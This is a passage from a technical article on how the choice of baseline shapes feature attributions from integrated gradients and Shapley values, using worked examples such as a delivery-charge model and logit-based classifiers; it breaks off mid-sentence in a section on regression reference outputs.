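# Choosing the baseline for feature attribution in regression and classification models

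## What feature attribution computes and why it needs a baseline

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question, a patient's age and blood pressure) and returns a number. An attribution method divides that number, or some part of it, among the features, and each feature's share is its attribution. People use attributions to find mistakes in a model or to decide whether to trust it. An eye specialist, for instance, may want to know which spots on a retinal scan raised a network's grade for diabetic damage.

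Much of the mathematics comes from economics. Lloyd Shapley (1953) and Robert Aumann and Shapley (1974) worked out rules for sharing a joint cost or gain among the people involved. Two widely used attribution methods, the Shapley value and integrated gradients, apply those rules to features instead of people.

These methods take the difference between the model's output for the input in question and its output for a second input, the baseline, and divide it among the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the feature's baseline value stands in for its absence. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*,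 compare the baseline to the road under a moving car. Speed only has meaning relative to something, and the road is such an obvious choice that nobody mentions it. The choice is rarely that obvious for models. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method whose scores add up to a total has a reference point, even if the user never sees it. Some methods, for example, automatically compare with an all-zero input.

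### Which number the attribution explains

Feature attribution treats a model as a function f from a list of features to a single number. Many models return several numbers, so someone has to choose which one to explain. Cui and Fan give the example of an object detector that returns a class score and four box coordinates for each object it finds. Each of these five outputs is a separate function with its own attributions. They argue that merging the five explanations into one picture changes the picture without explaining anything more.

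A classifier has one more choice to make. For each class it computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes the conversion is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)),

so a logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 2 means 88% and a logit of 10 means 99.995%. One can attribute either number. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote their definition for outputs between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities. More recent work often prefers the logit. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses it because the conversion curve goes flat near 0% and 100%, and a method that relies on slopes finds almost none there. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, also works with logits, on the ground that they are the scale on which a classifier's output is additive.

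A regression model predicts a quantity with a unit, such as a price, an amount of energy or the flow of a river. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attributions can inherit this unit. If the model predicts dollars, each feature gets an amount in dollars. Attributions of a classifier's logit are harder to read as amounts, and people mostly turn them into a heatmap or a list of the top few features. Users of a regression model may need the amounts themselves, for example to set a price, so the total they add up to matters more.

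### A linear model with several baselines

Take the simplest possible case, a model with two features:

f = 10 + 2a + b

Suppose f is a delivery charge in dollars, a is the parcel's weight in kilograms and b is the distance in kilometres. A parcel with a = 3 and b = 4 costs 20 dollars to deliver. How much of the 20 dollars is due to the weight?

The coefficients, 2 and 1, are the same for every parcel, so they describe how sensitive the charge is in general, not how each feature contributed to the charge for this delivery. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature value gives amounts specific to this delivery, 6 dollars for weight and 4 for distance. These add up to only 10 dollars, and the other 10 dollars of the charge belong to neither feature. This is because the calculation implicitly compares the delivery with a baseline parcel of zero weight going zero kilometres, for which the model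 charges 10 dollars.

With the baseline written out, the attribution of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its change from the baseline: 2 × (a − a′) for weight and 1 × (b − b′) for distance, where a′ and b′ are the baseline values. The same parcel then gets a different explanation from each baseline:

| Baseline (a′, b′) | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
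|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (5, 4) | 24 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| (−5, 0) | 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| (0, −10) | 0 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

With (3, 0) as the baseline, weight gets a score of zero, because both parcels weigh 3 kilograms and weight can't account for any of the 4-dollar difference between them. With (5, 4) as the baseline, weight gets a negative score, because this parcel is lighter than the baseline parcel. All the rows are correct, but they answer different questions. They explain why this delivery costs more than sending a parcel with no weight over no distance, more than handing the same parcel over at the counter, and less than sending a heavier parcel to the same address.

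In the last two rows, the output at the baseline is zero, so the attributions add up to the full 20 dollars. Letzgus and colleagues use such a point to rewrite a linear model as a sum over features with no constant term. But choosing a baseline with an output of zero does not determine the attributions to weight and distance, because many inputs give zero and they lead to different splits of the 20 dollars.

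The baseline (0, 0) can be a poor choice because a feature's zero often depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure it. Suppose the company weighs each parcel in its 5-kilogram crate. The recorded weight is now 8, the same price list reads f = 2a + b, and coefficient times value gives 16 and 4 instead of 6 and 4, although the parcel and the charge are the same. If we convert the baseline along with the input, so that zero weight becomes 5, the weight's attribution is 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 again. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the term affine scale invariance for the property that attributions stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. For example, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit should not change what the model's user learns about the temperature's share. A method can only have this property if the baseline is an explicit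 input that can be converted.

For this reason, some authors see the need for a baseline as a strength. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which covers weather and climate models, notes that an explicit baseline makes clear what question the attribution answers. It adds that choosing one is not trivial, because a "null" state of the atmosphere is ambiguous.

### Integrated gradients

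In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere. Most models are not linear, and then one has to decide where to measure it. The obvious place is the input itself, and a function of one variable is enough to show why that fails:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one feature, x, that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output changes by 1, and x should get all the credit because it is the only feature. One way to compute the attribution is to multiply the gradient (the slope) by the change in x. At the input the function is flat, so the attribution is zero. At the baseline the slope is 1 and the change in x is 2, so the attribution is 2, twice the true change in output. Using the gradient at the input violates a requirement they call sensitivity,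 which is that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

Their remedy is to measure the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. For feature i, with input x and baseline x′, the integrated gradient is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The factor in front is how far the feature has moved from its baseline value. The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for that feature, or how fast the output changes when this feature alone changes slightly. The bracket after it is the point at which the gradient is measured. This point is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. In between, all features move together in a straight line, so each is halfway at α = 0.5. Since α runs over an interval of length one, the integral is the average gradient along the line. The attribution is therefore a distance times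 an average slope, and it has the same unit as the prediction. If the feature is in kilograms and the prediction is in dollars, multiplying kilograms by dollars per kilogram gives dollars.

For the delivery charge, the average slope for weight is 2, so the formula again gives 3 × 2 = 6 from the baseline (0, 0). For the function that flattens out, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The distance is 2, so x correctly gets 1/2 × 2 = 1.

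The attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is completeness, and it takes three steps to derive. Let g(α) be the output of the model at the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α grows, each feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of all the integrated gradients.

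Completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) describes the size as the amount a feature contributed to the change in output, and the sign as the direction. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when someone uses the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. But completeness alone is a weak guarantee. Letzgus and colleagues note that any method's scores can be rescaled to add up to the change in output, and that the result is unlikely to reflect what each feature really did.

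Nobody solves the integral exactly for a large network. One picks a number of steps m, measures the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, and takes the average:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m

With five steps, the flattening function's slope is measured at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which gives an attribution of 0.8, a fifth too low. With 101 steps, the attribution is 0.99. The error is detectable because completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of its target, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum with its target every time and add steps if the two are not close. Practice has changed little since then, and *OPTIMUS-Prime*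 (2026), a method for explaining image models, uses 50 to 300 steps.

The formula is also undefined in some cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line from baseline to input runs along the kink where a = b, and the function has no gradient there. The formula still works when the line only crosses a kink, as at x = 1 above.

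### The Shapley value

The other method needs no gradients. Start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. Then do the same for every possible order of switching. A feature's Shapley value is the average change that its own switch caused. As a formula, for n features,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i switched) − f(S switched) ]

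where S runs over all sets of features that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Completeness holds here too: in any single order the switches lead from the baseline to the input, so the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), and so do their averages.

Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley. Other versions replace the single baseline with averages over training data. One of them averages the model's outputs for all training cases that agree with the input on the features switched so far. Sundararajan and Najmi tested it on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. It gave the other seven nonzero attributions even though the model ignored them, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

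The Shapley value and integrated gradients agree on a linear model, because switching a feature from its baseline value to its input value changes the output by the same amount regardless of which features have already been switched. They can differ when features interact. For example, let f = min(a, b), where a is the number of left gloves, b the number of right gloves and f the number of complete pairs. Moving from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1.

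The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which a and b can switch. If a switches first, the output stays at 0 because there are no right gloves yet, and b then raises it to 1. If b switches first, the output rises to 1 only when a switches. Each feature's attribution is the average, 1/2. Integrated gradients uses the gradients along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where a is smaller than b everywhere after the starting point. The output there equals a, so the gradient for b is zero and the attributions are 1 for a and 0 for b.

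Is the third right glove worth anything? Left gloves are the bottleneck, and a few more or fewer right gloves would change nothing, which speaks for (1, 0). Without any right gloves at all there would be no pair, which speaks for an even split. Sundararajan and colleagues, who had every reason to prefer their own method, admit that the choice here is "somewhat subjective". (Sundararajan and Najmi repeat the example with the input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. That is a slip, as their own definition gives 1/2 each.)

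For other functions, one method's answer looks better. When (a + b)³ goes from (0, 0) to (5, 1), the output rises by 216. Integrated gradients attribute 180 to a and 36 to b, matching the 5 to 1 ratio of their contributions to the sum, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients result "a bit more principled". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more extreme example, a¹⁰⁰ × b, where both features rise from 0 to 2. The Shapley value still attributes half of the increase to each feature, while integrated gradients attribute 100/101 of it to a.

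Integrated gradients and Shapley values are more closely related than these numbers suggest. The inputs between the baseline and the input being explained form a box, with those two points at opposite corners. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over paths along the edges. If one splits every feature into many small pieces and computes Shapley values for the pieces, the paths concentrate near the diagonal, and for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients.

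The choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients often depends on what one can compute. The number of model runs needed for an exact Shapley value doubles with each added feature. Letzgus and colleagues put the limit for most problems at 15 to 20 features, and even a small image has 10,000 pixels. With more features than that, one has to estimate the value by sampling. Integrated gradients need much less computation but do not work for models without gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees. The two methods also run the model on different inputs. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients follow a straight line through darker copies of the photograph, while Shapley values switch pixels one by one, which produces mixtures of black and real pixels that may be absent from the training data. However, integrated gradients use only the model's behaviour along this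 line, and Letzgus and colleagues warn that they can miss parts of its behaviour elsewhere.

Changing the baseline can change the attributions more than changing the method does. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product f = ab at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), both methods attribute 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), both attribute 0 to a and 1 to b.

### Why the axioms do not choose a baseline

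Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, or properties any good method should have. These include completeness, sensitivity and four others: a feature the model ignores gets zero; two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions; a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions; and interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. They claimed that only methods which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input could meet the main axioms, and that the straight line was the only path that treats interchangeable features alike.

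Both claims turned out to be too strong. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traced the problem with the path claim to a theorem about sharing costs, where costs never fall when somebody demands more and nobody's share is negative. The theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's output can fall as a feature grows, and the paper gives a counterexample. It repairs the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path. On a monotone path, each feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction. The methods that satisfy the expanded set of axioms are averages over monotone paths, and they include both integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved that each of four sets of conditions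 singles out integrated gradients. For example, it is the only method using a single monotone path that treats interchangeable features equally and satisfies affine scale invariance. They still think it unlikely that one method is best for every purpose.

These axioms don't help in choosing a baseline, because they all take it as given. Completeness fixes the total once f(x′) is known, and the other axioms limit how a method may split that total, but they all hold equally well for (0, 0), (3, 0) and (−5, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise picking a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output. They had mostly classifiers in mind. In the delivery charge example, no real parcel has a charge of zero, because that would require a negative weight or a negative distance.

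## Choosing a baseline for a classifier

The zero-output rule is to choose a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the model's output itself. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 95% probability of showing a fireboat and gives the baseline 0.1%. The pixels' attributions then add up to 94.9 percentage points, and we can tell a user, without mentioning a baseline, that the jets of water account for 60 of the 95 points.

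Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most deep networks have such a baseline. They used a black image for photographs, and for text they replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with zeros. No real word has an all-zero embedding, but they argued that training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of zero.

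A model can give a nonzero output for a black image. When Cui and Fan fed one to the object detector DETR, it still returned boxes and class scores. They recommend keeping the black image as the baseline anyway and using its output as the reference, because finding an input that produces a desired output is almost impossible in a deep network. They also argue that pixel values are the input for both people and models, and that zero is the natural starting point for those values. The attributions then explain the difference between the network's output for the image being explained and its output for the black image, so the user has to know the black image's output to interpret the sum of the attributions.

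### When zero means no evidence

Without any evidence about a photograph's class, a classifier with a thousand classes would give each one a probability of 0.1%, which is close enough to zero for the zero-output rule to work. In a two-class model, the rule makes sense for the logit but not for the probability. If the classes are "tumour" and "healthy", a tumour probability of zero means a healthy probability of 100%, so the input must contain strong evidence that the tissue is healthy. Without any evidence, the model should give each class 50%, which corresponds to a logit of 0.

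| Model | Output to explain | What an output of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | Probability of one class | Close to the 0.1% that each class gets if all are equally likely |
| Two classes | Probability of one class | Certainty that the other class is right |
| Two classes | Logit | 50% for each class, the decision boundary |
| Three or more classes | Logit of one class | Nothing by itself |

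The choice of baseline can greatly change the total attribution. If the model gives a scan a 97% tumour probability, its logit is 3.5. With a baseline at 50%, whose logit is 0, the feature attributions sum to 3.5. With a baseline at 0.1%, whose logit is −6.9, they sum to 10.4, and two thirds of that total reflects only the change from near certainty that the scan is healthy to a 50% tumour probability.

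To show that a baseline is uninformative, one has to look at the probabilities of all the classes. A near-zero probability for one class is not enough, even with a thousand classes, because a sharp photograph of a microscope also gets a near-zero probability for "elephant".

### Logits with more than two classes

With several classes, the softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

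probability of class k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. The third class has a probability of 9% in both cases, although its logit is 0 in one and 10 in the other, so a logit of zero has no fixed meaning here.

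The added number can also vary from input to input, and then it changes the attributions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can give the logits' gradients any structure without changing the predictions. It concludes that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

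Suppose a classifier has three classes with the logits a + 3b, 3b and 3b. The term 3b cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities depend only on a. But attributing the first logit at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0) gives 1 to a and 3 to b, so three quarters of the attribution goes to a feature that has no effect on any probability.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same problem in class activation maps, which are heatmaps computed as weighted sums of a network's internal feature maps. Adding the same amount to a feature map's weight for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature more prominent in the heatmap.

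One simple remedy is to centre the logits by subtracting their average. In the example, the average is 3b + a/3, so the first centred logit is 2a/3, and b correctly gets zero attribution. Another is to attribute the difference between two logits, such as the first minus the second, which is a in the example.

The two remedies have different neutral points. The centred logits are all zero exactly when all classes are equally likely, but a single centred logit is zero whenever that class's logit equals the average. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the middle class has a centred logit of 0 even though the model clearly prefers the first class. A logit difference is zero when the two classes tie, regardless of the other classes' logits. That suits a question like "why a husky and not a wolf?", but husky and wolf can also tie on an image that the model confidently classifies as a teapot.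 The distinction doesn't matter in a two-class model with a single logit, because that logit is already the difference between the two classes.

### Equal scores for all classes

Many authors hold that a neutral output should favour no class. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes inputs that are uninformative with respect to humans, the data and the model. A black image looks empty to people, but it is decisive for a classifier that sorts black images from white ones. The average training image is typical of the data, but it may still be informative to the model. Tan therefore looks for the input at which the model's class probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when all classes are equally likely.

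In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) use the same neutral point but specify only the output. Their method starts from the image and changes it step by step until the predictions approach equal probabilities. They also allow other targets. Someone comparing two classes can aim for a tie between them or for a prediction that favours a chosen rival. If the search stops short of its target, completeness holds for the endpoint it reached, and they advise reporting separately how far the search missed.

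The argument for equal scores is that the attributions then explain everything that moved the model from indecision to its prediction. The weakness is that many inputs have equal scores. Consider a two-class model with two features and the logit

f = 2a + b − 1

At the input (1, 1) the logit is 2, which is a probability of 88%. Here are the attributions for four baselines:

| Baseline (a′, b′) | Logit at baseline | Probability at baseline | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
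|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 27% | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The zero input scores higher for the other class, so the attributions computed from it add up to 3 instead of 2. The other three baselines are on the decision boundary, so they are all neutral by the equal-scores definition, yet b gets half the credit with one of them and none with another. Moving the baseline along the boundary can produce any split of the 2 units, including splits in which one feature gets a negative share.

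### The nearest point on the decision boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, try to remove this freedom. They require the baseline to be the point closest to the explained input among those on the decision boundary and within the range of the training data. In the table above, this point is (0.2, 0.6).

If the baseline is a distant point on the decision boundary, the line from it to the input may cross the boundary again, and integrated gradients will then include slopes from a part of the boundary that has little to do with this input. Using the closest boundary point prevents this, because any second crossing would be even closer to the input.

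Their search for boundary points starts at an ordinary input. At each step, it picks a random training example of the class with the lower predicted probability and moves towards it. The length of the step depends on how far the probability is from 50%. At 90%, for example, the search goes 40% of the way to the example. It stops when the probability is within a chosen tolerance of 50%, and the steps can shrink over time so that it does not bounce back and forth forever. The user runs the search many times and takes the boundary point nearest to the input.

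A boundary point must exist between any two examples that the model puts in different classes, because a continuous output has to pass through 50% to get from one class to the other. A search can still fail to reach a boundary point if its steps shrink too quickly.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search on four synthetic datasets with two classes each. Two datasets had two features, one had three, and the fourth consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of the 5,290 features carried information about the class. On the two-feature data, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a method that computes it exactly. On the other two datasets, they could only compare two-dimensional projections. They name the lack of real data and the use of only integrated gradients as main limitations.

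Their rule also has a problem that more data would not solve, which is that when the logit is linear, each feature gets the same share of the attribution for every input. The shortest path from the input to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient, and the attribution multiplies that change by the coefficient again, so each share is proportional to the square of the coefficient. If the coefficients are 2 and 1, the first feature always gets four fifths. The squaring also explains why their attributions came out positive for every feature, which they count as an advantage.

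For example, the input (2, −1) also has a logit of 2. The zero baseline gives it attributions of 4 and −1, showing that the negative value of b counted against the class. The nearest boundary point gives 1.6 and 0.4, exactly as for (1, 1). Morasso and colleagues recognise that the sign of an attribution is no longer informative with this baseline. They recommend examining the two factors in integrated gradients separately: the distance from the baseline and the average slope. In a medical application, the slope would indicate whether a larger hippocampus (a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease) pushes the prediction towards "healthy".

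The nearest boundary point also depends on the units of the features. Suppose we record b in units a tenth the size, so that 1 becomes 10 and the coefficient becomes 0.1. The model is the same, but the nearest boundary point changes, and the attributions change from 1.6 and 0.4 to 1.995 and 0.005. Well-separated classes also cause a problem, because the boundary then runs through the gap between them, where there is little training data. Requiring the baseline to be on the boundary then conflicts with requiring it to be among the data.

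### Class frequencies

A baseline that gives both classes equal scores is an odd choice when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and the model gives one patient a probability of 50%. With a baseline on the decision boundary, this patient's attributions add up to zero, so there is no difference to explain. But the model puts the patient's risk at fifty times the average, and a doctor would want to know why. If the baseline output is instead 1%, which is what one would predict without knowing anything about the patient, its logit is −4.6 and the attributions add up to 4.6.

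The difficulty is that class frequencies depend on the population. A disease may affect 1% of people screened and 30% of a specialist's patients. Developers also often balance their training data so that each class is equally common, and a model trained this way starts from a 50% probability of disease even if the disease is rare.

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) use frequencies in a related way in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*. Their classifier sorts simulated particle collisions into a signal class, which contains a hypothetical heavy quark, and a background class made up of ten known processes, some much more common than others. They compared an all-zero baseline with attributions averaged over about 200 background collisions, weighting the processes first equally and then by how often each occurs. The zero baseline is clearly flawed here because an angle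 of zero is a specific direction rather than a missing value.

Bardhan and colleagues compared the baselines by ranking the features by each set of attributions and training new classifiers on the top few. With up to about 15 features, both background averages led to more accurate classifiers than the zero baseline, and the frequency weights did slightly better than equal weights. This is decent evidence that the zero baseline produced a worse ranking, but weaker evidence about the original model, because a feature can be useful to a new classifier without having mattered much to the original. The weights also describe frequencies within the background class, so the experiment does not test the 1% reference output from the medical example.

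### A baseline from the opposite class

Background collisions are far from neutral, because a good classifier gives them a very low probability of containing a signal. Some authors choose such baselines deliberately. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that software cuts them into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. To explain why a model found a tumour, the paper uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. This matches the question a pathologist would ask, which is how the slide differs from healthy tissue.

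They also object to the alternatives. A list of zeros may not resemble any real patch and may have an unintended meaning to the network. The average patch is biased towards the most common class. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, in which case the comparison hides the features that matter.

An opposite-class baseline brings its own content into the explanation. The attributions depend on which healthy slides one picks, and a feature can get a high score because those slides were unusual.

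Vu and colleagues change the output as well as the baseline, attributing the squared distance between the logits at the input and at the baseline. With a single logit, this is the squared difference. For f = 2a + b − 1 with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the difference is 3 and its square is 9, of which a gets 6 and b gets 3. If we swap the input and the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients change from 2 and 1 to −2 and −1, but the squared version still gives 6 and 3. Its total therefore doesn't show whether the features moved the model towards the class or away from it. With several classes, adding the same function of the input to all the logits also changes the squared distance, which is the problem that centring solves.

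Their experiments provide little evidence about which baseline to choose, because every method that needed one used the same opposite-class baseline. The results compare ways of using that baseline. Each test started with patches from the opposite class, replaced them with the slide's own patches in order of attribution, and measured how soon the model reached the right answer. On slides with breast cancer metastases, their method scored 0.950 with one classifier and 0.965 with another, while integrated gradients scored 0.891 and 0.962. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, scored about the same as integrated gradients, at 0.893 and 0.961. A test that starts from opposite-class patches may also favour methods that do the same.

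### Why a neutral score is not enough

An input that produces the chosen neutral output can still be a bad baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an adversarial image, which has tiny changes designed to fool a network. Invisible changes to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If this is the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions will contain traces of the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore want the baseline to have no signal as well as a near-zero score, so that whatever shows up in the attributions comes from the input. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this standard, and they prefer black because it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

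But with a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model relies on it heavily, just as weight got no credit when both parcels weighed 3 kilograms. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a killer whale whose black parts are missing from the heatmap. Its other example is a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but gets no attribution for the predicted risk when the baseline is all zeros. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

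Giving black pixels no credit is defensible if black stands for "nothing there". But the black parts of a killer whale are part of the animal, and a model may well use them to recognise it.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several ways around the problem, using an image classifier with a thousand classes:

- The maximum-distance image sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its actual value. No pixel can match the baseline, but the baseline now contains a lot of information about the photograph, including the outlines of objects.
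- A blurred copy looks to people like an image with the information removed. It favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when one blurs the image.
- Random noise treats all colours alike. Some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, so one has to average over many noise images.
- Real training images, again averaged, avoid the assumption that neighbouring pixels are unrelated.

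For 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they then replaced the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline scores better on this test when it resembles the method used to remove pixels. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline, and pointed out that nobody knows the correct attributions for such a network.

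Researchers are still working on the problem of dark objects. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) proposes averaging over Gaussian noise centred on mid-grey, with extreme values cut off at black and white. The paper scales pixels from −1 (black) to 1 (white), so a zero image is grey. A "zero baseline" and a "black baseline" can therefore be different images, depending on how the developer scales the pixels.

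### Training the model to be neutral

All these approaches take the model as given and look for a suitable input. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues instead chose the input first and trained the model to give a neutral output for it. Taly had helped to write the zero-output rule a year earlier, but for this two-class problem they chose an output of 0.5 because it is equally far from both confident answers.

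Their networks predicted whether a molecule would bind to a protein. The natural baseline was an empty molecule, with all atom and bond features set to zero, but the networks did not give it a neutral score by default. So the team added it to the training data with contradictory labels. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the empty molecule labeled "binds" and 33 copies labeled "does not bind". The best prediction for such evenly split labels is 0.5, which the networks learned to give the empty molecule.

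A chemist would see this baseline as empty, and the model's prediction for it is neutral. The attributions were useful for checking what a network had learned. The team had made up the binding rules, so they knew which atoms should matter. One rule required three particular groups of atoms. A network trained on it was almost perfectly accurate on new molecules, but for one molecule the attributions pointed to the wrong atoms. When the team altered the molecule at those atoms without breaking the rule, the predicted probability of binding fell from 97% to 20%, so the network had learned something other than the rule.

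The method filled two thirds of each batch with copies of an empty molecule, and it only works before or during training. Someone who has to explain a finished model would need to retrain it, and would then be explaining a different model. The method also doesn't determine whether 0.5 is the right reference output. McCloskey and colleagues had balanced their main datasets so that half of the molecules were binders, which meant that equal scores for the two classes matched the class frequencies. In drug discovery, where very few candidates bind, equal scores would be far from the class frequencies.

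### Does a classifier need only one baseline?

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, which is mainly about a regression model for global temperature, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) claim that a single baseline should be enough for classification. A question about a prediction usually has the form "why this, as opposed to that?". They argue that in classification the classes already provide the alternative, whereas in regression the baseline has to provide it. The single baseline should give all classes the same likelihood, so that it contains no information.

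With a fixed baseline, one can still compare different pairs of classes by changing the output being attributed. For example, one can attribute the difference between the husky and wolf logits, or between the husky and fox logits. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the attributions for a difference between two logits equal the difference between their attributions, so once each logit has been attributed, one doesn't have to run the method again for each pair.

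But the classes only supply a contrast between outputs, and attributions also depend on the baseline input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with three common baselines. On DiffID, a quality score where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a zero image, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy. The scores of a method that takes a different path from baseline to input varied much less, between 0.31 and 0.35, so a better path can reduce the dependence on the baseline.

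More than one input can be neutral, as the example with the logit 2a + b − 1 shows. The baselines (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both give each class a probability of exactly 50%, but the first gives b half the credit and the second gives it none. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore could not defend their argument by replying that at most one of these three images is truly neutral and that one should use that one. For a two-class model, their argument supports a single reference output but doesn't determine which input to use as the baseline.

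Some questions about a classifier don't involve the contrast between classes. If a patient's scan got a tumour probability of 60% last year and a new scan gets 90% this year, both scans fall in the same class, but the doctor may want to know what changed. The right baseline for that question is last year's scan.

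## Choosing the reference output for a regression model

Zero is a suitable reference output for a classifier when it means that the model has no evidence. In a regression model, zero is often an arbitrary point on the scale of the predicted quantity. For example, a forecast of 0 °C is as definite as a forecast of 20 °C, and a model needs just as much information to make it.

### Changing the scale

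Suppose the formula from the delivery example, f = 10 + 2a + b, now predicts tomorrow's temperature in degrees Celsius from two instrument readings, a and b. At the input (3, 4), the forecast is 20 °C. The zero-output rule requires a baseline with a forecast of 0 °C, such as (−5, 0). Attribution then divides the 20-degree difference between the two readings, giving 16 to a and 4 to b.

If the same model reports in kelvin, the forecast is 293.15 and an output of zero means absolute zero, the lowest temperature possible. The rule now demands a different baseline. If we again keep b at 0 and adjust only a, the results are:

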